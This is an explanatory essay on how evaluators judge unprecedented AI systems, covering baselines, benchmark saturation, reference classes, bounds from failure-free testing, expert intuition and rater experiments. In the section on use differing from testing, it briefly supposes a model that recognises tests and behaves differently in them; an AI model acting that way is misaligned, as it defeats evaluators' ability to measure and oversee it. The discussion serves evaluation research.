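# Judging first-of-their-kind AI systems without a baseline or experienced evaluators

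## What evaluators lack when a system has no close predecessor

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's pre-release tests and its judgment of the risks, Anthropic acknowledged that its view of what a model can do rests more and more on "subjective judgments" and less on easily read measurements. The model had scored so high on many of the company's tests that the scores no longer showed how capable it was, so the company fell back on trends in past results and the impressions of staff who had used it.

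Evaluators at AI developers, outside testing organisations and government institutes mostly judge a new system by what they know of older ones. This works less well for a first-of-its-kind system, which differs so much from earlier systems in ability or behaviour that experience with them may not be a reliable guide. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that every evaluation is a prediction. A university admits applicants on test scores because it expects the scores to predict how they will do in their studies, and an evaluator who declares a system fit for use is similarly predicting how it will perform on untested cases. When the system has no close predecessor, the evaluator may lack a baseline, a reference class, or practice with feedback on similar systems.

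### Baselines, reference classes and practised evaluators

A baseline is what evaluators compare a result against, such as human performance, an earlier model, or the world without AI. A score of 70% on a chemistry test is poor if working chemists average 90% and remarkable if they average 40%.

Collecting a human baseline takes work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and tools. For tests of hazardous knowledge, the baseline often has to come from specialists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified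 them and how they were recruited. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference.

Many test designers do not report a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests of image understanding and found a baseline in 49 of them. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for its human participants. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that without a human comparison, readers of a capability claim cannot tell how the system compares with a professional.

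Even an existing baseline can be unreliable. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Any error in the human times therefore affects the model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, meaning how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had taken the harder tasks. An inaccurate baseline therefore distorts estimates of one model's ability more than estimates of how fast models are improving.

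A reference class is the set of past cases that an evaluator considers similar enough to the current one to supply a base rate. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver looks up how often other 19-year-olds crash. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and researchers have studied the reliability of earlier agents in conventional software and older forms of AI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear whether that work applies to present agents, which often run on large language models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the earlier agents belong in the reference class.

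It is harder to say how much relevant practice evaluators lack. People learn to judge well by making many judgments of the same kind and soon finding out which were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who has evaluated ten earlier models may have learned to judge those models this way. But a first-of-its-kind system has no outcomes to learn from yet, and habits formed on its predecessors may suit it poorly.

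### An invented model that scores 98% on everything

Suppose a developer trains a model that answers 98% of the questions correctly on every test its evaluators have. The evaluators lack both a baseline for comparison and experience with similar systems, and each gap leads them into a different mistake.

Without a baseline, evaluators misjudge the size of the ability. If a model scores 98% on a set of tests, specialists might score 99%, making the model roughly their equal, or 70%, putting it far ahead of them. The tests' ceiling makes this worse, because the last 2% may consist of questions with faulty answer keys, so that a slightly better model and a vastly better one would both score 98%. Burden similarly notes that two systems that each score 99% may differ in ability if the test does not discriminate well among high performers.

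Now suppose the evaluators recruit specialists, who average 85%. The evaluators then know how the model compares with specialists, but not how likely it is to cause trouble after release. Twenty earlier models scored above 90% on these tests, and one turned out to have a serious fault, which gives a base rate of 5%. However, those twenty models answered single questions, while the new one works unattended for days. If the twenty do not belong in its reference class, 5% may be far too low or too high, and running the same tests again will not reveal the error.

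Finally, someone has to read what the model produces outside the tests, such as a forty-page plan for repairing a company's computer network. Reviewers who checked hundreds of such plans by older models learned to associate mistakes with clumsy phrasing and missing steps. Suppose the new model's plan is fluent and complete but rests on a false assumption, and the reviewers approve it. This is a false pass, the approval of an output or system that they should have rejected. They may also reject a sound plan because its method is unfamiliar. In both cases they have misread a single piece of evidence, and neither the specialists' average nor the base rate corrects the misreading.

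### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

An organisation that cannot check a judgment directly will often ask several people and see whether they agree. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same rating. Statisticians usually correct it for chance, and a common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Accuracy is the share of ratings that match the facts. Calibration is the match between a rater's stated confidence and how often the rater is right. For example, a well-calibrated rater who is "90% sure" of each of a hundred judgments is right about ninety times.

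Raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate or poorly calibrated. In an invented example, three raters inspect four pieces of code written by a new model, and each is 90% confident in every verdict.

| Code | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Established later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidy, well commented | sound | sound | sound | flawed |
| B: tidy, well commented | sound | sound | sound | flawed |
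| C: terse, unfamiliar method | flawed | flawed | flawed | sound |
| D: terse, unfamiliar method | flawed | flawed | flawed | sound |

Every pair of raters agrees on all four items, so pₒ is 1. Each rater calls half the items sound, so pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 1, the highest possible value. Yet all twelve judgments are wrong. The raters were also very badly calibrated, since they claimed 90% confidence. All three relied on a rule they had learned from older models, that tidy code is sound code. A fourth rater with the same background would have made the panel look more reliable without making it more accurate.

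Calibration alone doesn't show that a rater can tell good code from bad. Two of the four items here were sound, so a rater who gave every item a 50% chance of being sound would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between them.

### The usual methods and what they take for granted

Evaluators mostly rely on automated tests, human ratings, expert red-teaming and comparison with the previous model. Using any of these methods means assuming that the new system resembles the old ones in some way, though that way can differ from method to method.

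An automated test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its users assume that the difficulty still suits the system. In the formal model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question is most informative when its difficulty θ is close to the ability c of the leading systems, and becomes less informative as the gap grows. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing information, and replacements become more expensive because only scarce experts can write questions at the new level. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, but it matches what happens to real tests.

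That process ends in saturation, when a system scores so high on a test that the test no longer shows how able it is. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. They look for tests whose leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet observed. Their index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. To keep very large tests from dominating, they count only the square root of the number of questions, so a 400-question test counts as 20. If the two scores on that test are 98% and 96%, R is about 0.37 and S is about 0.87, which they label high saturation. If all 400 questions are counted, S drops to 0.06, which they label low. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the figure of 29,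 because switching between these two ways of counting barely changed the ranking across their sample but left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same band. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band.

The index also misses a limitation of the test when a system has no close predecessor. If the invented model scores 98% and the fifth-best model scores 70%, S falls to about 0.001. The test separates the leading models very well, but it cannot show how far above 98% the invented model's ability reaches.

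Saturation also makes new models harder to compare with old ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of recent leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer publish scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several models had passed 90%. Developers may also have other reasons for omitting these scores, such as cost. Evaluators may be left with too few tests that both old and new models have taken.

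Users of a benchmark also assume that it measures the same thing in the new system as it did in the old one. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, and the score is worthless as a measure of its intelligence.

Unfamiliarity with a system is a serious problem for a rule-out, the judgment that the system lacks a specified dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish only a lower bound on ability. Success proves that a system has an ability, but failure may mean that the evaluators did not know how to bring it out. In one security benchmark, the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. After other researchers changed the software around the model, it exploited 71% in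 a single attempt and all of them in several. Evaluators who know a family of models well have some idea how to get the best out of it, but they have less idea how to do so with an unfamiliar system.

In human rating, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, or score each output on a scale. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list both formats and warn that the order in which raters see the outputs can bias them. Human rating also relies on the raters' own assumption of continuity, which is that the signs of good work have not changed.

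Red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful help or behaviour out of a system, depends on their knowing where to look. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluators testing for misuse must be better than real attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and no expert can probe for a threat that nobody has conceived. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) notes that red-teamers may also work from undocumented or arbitrary definitions of what they are testing, which makes their findings hard to verify later.

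Comparing a new model with its predecessor is attractive because it needs no absolute scale. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a clear finding about a single task, but to judge what Fable 5 can do, an evaluator must already know how capable Opus 4.6 was and must decide whether the right comparison is people with an older model or people with no AI.

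### The case for continuity

Most new models may not be the first of their kind. Developers often refine their existing methods, and if progress is steady, an evaluator who treats a new model as a somewhat better version of the last one will rarely be far wrong.

The research group Epoch AI tested this steadiness in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted later results. A single straight line did best on one measure, while the other three were best fitted by a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each group advanced steadily, but the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 brought a one-off jump and a pace two to three times as fast. An evaluator who extended the old line at that moment would have guessed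 too low. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so progress may have sped up without a break. The three measures that sped up come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress in other areas may have been different.

Steady growth in an average score is weaker evidence about any single ability, because an index that pools many tests can rise evenly while one skill jumps and another stalls. Safety frameworks often rely on milder precursors appearing before a dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could appear together, for instance if one underlying advance caused both. Their objection shows that steady overall scores do not guarantee advance warning of a particular dangerous skill, but it does not establish how often such surprises occur.

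Novelty comes in degrees, and a model can be new in some fields but not others. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, a large improvement over earlier models. But for help with known chemical and biological weapons, the company judged the model's profile effectively similar to that of its predecessors.

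## Theory: estimating probabilities when no comparable case exists

When a model is new in some fields and familiar in others, evaluators can compare it with several sets of past systems, and each set may give a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which is much older than computing.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An outcome may be common in one of these classes and rare in another. A smoker who runs marathons, for example, belongs to the class of smokers, who die younger than average, and to the class of marathon runners, who die older. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable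 statistics exist. His rule doesn't determine which class to use for the smoker if nobody has counted deaths among smokers who run marathons, because neither larger class contains the other.

Suppose an evaluator wants the probability that a new language model, far more capable than its predecessor, will show a serious fault within six months of release. The evaluator could look up the record of all software releases, all language models, or the few language models that made a similarly large jump in capability. The counts in this table are invented.

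| Reference class | Past cases | Serious faults | Base rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software releases | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% | 0.14% to 0.27% |
| All language models | 300 | 9 | 3% | 1.4% to 5.6% |
| Language models that made a large jump | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |

The base rate is a hundred times higher among models that made a large jump than among all software. The software figure is precise, but most of those 20,000 programs have little in common with the model. The five large-jump models resemble it most, but one fault among five leaves the true rate very uncertain. An evaluator following Reichenbach's rule would probably choose the 300 language models, where the statistics are decent, but this ignores the jump, which was the reason for concern. People may also disagree about which models made a large jump.

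Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the reference class problem, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency. If he is right, an evaluator can't escape it by treating probabilities as degrees of belief. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional. There is then no single probability of a fault, only a probability given that the system is a language model, another given that it made a large jump, and so on. But he concedes that someone who has to act must still choose among these numbers. Devanesan, in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), makes a similar point about medicine, that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the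 patient should determine it.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large set of predictions but cannot solve it for any individual case. An evaluator judging one unprecedented model therefore cannot rely on these tools to solve it.

### The outside view

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the case itself and imagines how it will unfold. One who takes the outside view sets most of the details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman had once worked with a team writing a school curriculum that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. When the team made that estimate, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had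 never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned the outside view into a procedure in which planners choose a class of past projects, find out how far those projects exceeded their budgets, and adjust the new budget to match.

Statistical predictions from past cases have usually matched or beaten case-by-case expert judgment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with human experts. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while 65 showed no difference. However, a formula needs many similar past cases, and it goes out of date if conditions change. A first-of-its-kind system has no such cases, and its arrival changes conditions.

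Critics of the outside view object that the choice of reference class determines the estimate. A forum post, *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, points out that a forecaster can almost always find a class that gives the desired result. In the invented example, a developer could use the outside view to defend an estimate of 0.2%, and a critic could use it to defend 20%. Forecasters can limit this freedom by fixing the class before they look up its record, or by reporting the rate for every class they consider defensible. The choice hardly matters if those rates all lie between 2% and 4%, but if they range from 0.2% to 20%, past cases do not settle the question, and an evaluator who reports a single figure hides that.

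Someone has to decide whether to release the model even if evaluators refuse to estimate probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities that experts derived from qualitative judgment, and they have to use these when doing nothing is itself a choice.

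### What a run of clean tests proves

Evaluators can also test the new system itself, which seems to avoid comparison with other systems altogether. Suppose it fails on each use with an unknown probability p, independently of what happened on other uses. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

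(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that fails at that rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Evaluators would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

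The bound depends only on the number of tests, so it can be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, explains that regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and warns that the rule can make some of them look more common than they are. In a trial with 300 patients, every unobserved side effect gets an upper limit of 1%, including those the drug cannot cause.

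Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives a best estimate instead of a bound. Laplace assumed at the outset that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next use is also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). For 1,000 clean tests, this puts the chance of failure on the next use at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, a third of the upper bound. The same assumption gives the chance that the next m uses are all clean:

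∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the estimated probability of seeing no failures is about one half for another 1,000 uses and 0.1% for a million. A developer who then releases the system to many people should therefore expect failures.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives more weight than Laplace's starting assumption to rates near 0 and 1, and halves the estimate to 0.05%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice, and that using the 95% bound out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, suppose a new model has passed 100 tests without a failure, while an old one failed 20 times in 1,000. A cautious evaluator who compares the new model's upper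 bound of 3% with the old model's 2% will keep the old model, even though Laplace's rule puts the new model's rate at about 1%, half the old one's. The paper recommends putting all available information into the starting assumption. For a first-of-its-kind system, though, that information would have to come from other systems, so the evaluator would still need to choose a reference class.

### When use differs from testing

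Both calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of future uses. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 short requests without a failure, and that after release 90% of uses are short requests and 10% are long tasks that the model carries out unattended. The failure rate in use is 0.9 × pₛ + 0.1 × pₗ, where pₛ is the rate on short requests and pₗ the rate on long tasks. The tests give an upper bound of 0.3% for pₛ but no bound for pₗ, which could be as high as 100%. The upper bound on the failure rate in use is therefore 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.3%. Running a million short requests would lower it only to about 10.0%.

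The 1,000 tests are no evidence that long tasks are similar to short ones, though an evaluator who argues that they probably are may be right. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about ability. If a system answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from a standard set. The mismatch would be worse if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them.

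Evaluators can also have less evidence than the number of tests suggests. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 basic questions and the model treats each group of rewordings alike, the evaluators have in effect run 50 tests, and the bound is about 6%. Missed failures also raise the bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. If graders catch only half of a model's failures, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean tests doubles to 0.6%. This correction is hard to apply to an unfamiliar system, because graders who have never seen its typical mistakes do not know what share of them they catch.

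### Very reliable software

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a program meets a requirement like civil aviation's, that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

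A strong prior belief reduces the testing required, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially have believed in the million hours beforehand. The developer's record could support such a belief. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success. That still leaves about an 8% chance of failure, and the estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between software products. They asked whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire control system. An AI developer who cites ten safe releases in support of an eleventh model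 must likewise ask how similar the new model is to the earlier ones.

Finding and fixing faults also closes the gap slowly, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. In principle, engineers can gain confidence by changing a trusted design a little at a time and running each version long enough to build a track record. This works less well for complex software than for simple machines, and a developer cannot use it for a model that differs greatly from earlier ones.

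Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and scoring could be trusted. They also argued that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and what engineers know about systems of that type. They rejected the common reading of the earlier paper as setting one fixed limit, such as one in 10,000.

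Language models fail much more often than aircraft software, and evaluators can learn a great deal about everyday errors from a few thousand tests. Testing is harder for failures so harmful that one in a million uses would be too many. At the time of the 1993 paper, British guidelines for safety-critical software in nuclear power stations did not allow an assumed failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, whatever the supplier claimed. Plant designers therefore had to add separate safety mechanisms so that the station's safety did not depend on nearly perfect software.

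### The chance that the argument is wrong

Evaluators who cannot run three million tests may instead reason their way to a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such reasoning gives the probability of a catastrophe only on condition that the reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

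P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the evaluators refined their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 10,000. The correction matters much less when the estimated risk is already high, since adding one in 10,000 to a 5% risk changes little.

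Ord and colleagues roughly gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed by using an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to leading journals. This is a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put one such risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to measure. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the safety case. The safety case had counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, although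 nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a more extreme figure from a physicist, who mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the later Large Hadron Collider. Even if the calculation was right, a listener could not reasonably be that confident of safety, because people make mistakes in calculations far more often than that.

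An AI rule-out has the same structure. It is sound only if the evaluators thought of every relevant threat and got the model to show everything it can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also lists the assumption that any system with the dangerous ability would pass the test tasks. Suppose each of these three assumptions has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86%, so there is a 14% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk given a flaw is again 1%, the total risk is at least about one in 700, even if the evaluators calculated a much smaller one.

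Ord and colleagues accept that, for estimates in general, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. This reasoning need not forbid dropping a pencil just because nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. Without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. That argument is weaker for a capable AI system, because people have described plausible mechanisms for disaster, so evaluators have to estimate the risk.

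A second argument can reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only one case in 10,000, and the contribution from flaws drops to one in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were difficult for every team. Two groups evaluating an unfamiliar model could likewise overlook the same ability because neither had seen it before.

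The formula's weak point is its inputs. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what probability to assign to a disaster if the safety argument fails. The chance of a flaw is also uncertain, because it is estimated from retraction rates for biomedical papers, and it is doubtful whether an evaluation of a new AI system belongs in that reference class. The calculation is still useful for showing when a very small stated risk is not credible, even if the figure of one in 700 above is no better than the guesses behind it.

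### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts often judge without explicit calculation, and sometimes very well. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied its successes in people such as fire commanders. They agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of patterns learned earlier. It deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

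Nurses who care for newborn babies meet the conditions of both regularity and practice. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because the illness has early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants and learned what happened to them. People who pick stocks fail the regularity condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. An experienced firefighter can fail the practice condition when a skyscraper burns after unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its supports. The fire follows physical laws like any other, but the firefighter has never had a chance to learn how such a fire develops.

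Evaluators of a first-of-its-kind system are mostly in the position of that firefighter. The system's behaviour, including its mistakes, may well follow recognisable patterns, but no one has had time to learn them. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that a good track record could justify confidence in evaluators' forecasts, but that no such records existed yet. They added that evaluators may see too few generations of models to build one before the models become dangerous.

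The prospects are better for some judgments than for others. An evaluator who reads code the new model has written and then runs it learns within minutes whether it works. After several weeks and a few hundred such cases, the evaluator has had real practice with this system. Kahneman and Klein note that not all skills take years to acquire, and a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. An evaluator could therefore eventually meet both conditions for judging short pieces of code, though not on the day the model arrives.

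An evaluator who wrongly judges that a model lacks a dangerous ability may not find out for months, if ever, so a long period without contrary evidence could mean the judgment was correct or just lucky. If the evaluator judges the model dangerous and the developer withholds it, nobody sees what a release would have done. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected them. Similarly, an evaluator who recommends strict safeguards and then sees no harm may conclude that the model was harmless, when the safeguards had prevented the harm.

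Skill at one kind of judgment can make an evaluator overconfident about another. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are expert in some of their tasks but not in others, such as auditors who handle accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. These professionals often cannot tell where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide. After a month of correctly predicting which of a model's programs will run, an evaluator may feel equally sure that the model is safe to leave unattended, even though nothing in that month tested whether it is.

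## Experiments on raters: novices, subject experts and people used to AI output

Two kinds of experience help people judge an AI system's work. Knowledge of the subject lets a translator notice that a translated sentence has lost the original meaning, or an engineer notice a fault in code. Experience with similar systems teaches people what their mistakes usually look like. When a system is the first of its kind, subject experts still have their knowledge, but nobody has experience with that kind of system. Few experiments cleanly separate the two kinds of experience, but the available experiments together give some idea of how much each contributes.

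### Untrained readers and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote far more fluently than earlier language models, and most people had never read anything like its output. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested how well such people could recognise it. They recruited 780 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read five short passages of one kind (stories, news articles or recipes) and rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Half of the participants read a mix of human and GPT-3 texts, and the other half read a mix of human texts and texts by GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2.

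Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants who judged GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, and those who judged GPT-3 were right 49.9%. Accuracy on stories dropped the most, from 62% to 48%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, because the researchers threw out the work of people who gave vague or copied explanations. Participants in both groups chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time, so their confidence did not reflect the harder task.

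Participants' mistakes were mostly to take machine text for human writing. They called about 65% of the passages in the GPT-3 groups human and recognised only about 36% of the GPT-3 texts. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons in 150 of the explanations and found that nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, while a quarter concerned content. One participant wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer". Another thought a machine could not have described a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, although GPT-3 had written that. These participants were looking for faults that GPT-3 rarely had. Participants also disagreed about spelling mistakes, which some took as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

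Brief training helped only a little. The researchers tried three kinds on another 1,170 people. The best, three practice passages with the right answers and explanations, raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% overall, but the gain was not statistically significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The share of "definitely" answers rose much more, from about 50% to 65%, so the training may have made people more overconfident.

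Guessing who wrote a text differs from judging its quality. A reader who cannot tell whether a machine wrote a recipe may still notice that it calls for far too much salt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well novices judge quality, but better evidence that people who have never encountered a new kind of system rely on outdated ideas of what machines do badly and feel no less confident.

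### The dispute over human parity in translation

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reports that a system built by Microsoft researchers translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. It defines parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for human and machine translations. A system can meet this definition because its translations are good or because the test is insensitive, since raters who scored at random would find no difference either. Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time in random order, which was the accepted method in the field.

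Microsoft also released its data, and two groups soon used it to repeat the comparison in other ways. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowd workers with professional translators, who averaged nearly 14 years of experience. The translators saw a human translation and a machine translation of the same Chinese text, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better expressed the original meaning.

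| What the translators compared | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The professionals also found no significant difference between the human and machine translations when they rated single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations when they rated whole articles. In one article the machine had translated the name of an app in three ways, as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", while the human translator had used one name throughout. A rater who sees only one of these sentences can't notice the inconsistency. Raters therefore needed to see more than one sentence at a time to catch this kind of error, even if they were experts in translation. When the professionals judged only how well the English read, they preferred the human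 translations for both single sentences and whole articles.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual people without translation training rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The raters saw the sentences in their original order, each with the sentences before and after it. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation was rated 2.2 and Microsoft's 1.2 based on the professionals' rankings. Based on the other group's rankings, the ratings were 1.3 and 0.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement was low in both groups but higher among the professionals, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 against 0.13.

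The three raters without translation training were researchers in language technology. They probably knew more about translation software than the professionals did, yet they saw less difference between the machine's work and the human's. This suggests that knowledge of the subject mattered more here than familiarity with the technology. But five raters are too few to be sure, and their native languages may also have affected the results. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English text, whereas one of the two professionals was a native English speaker.

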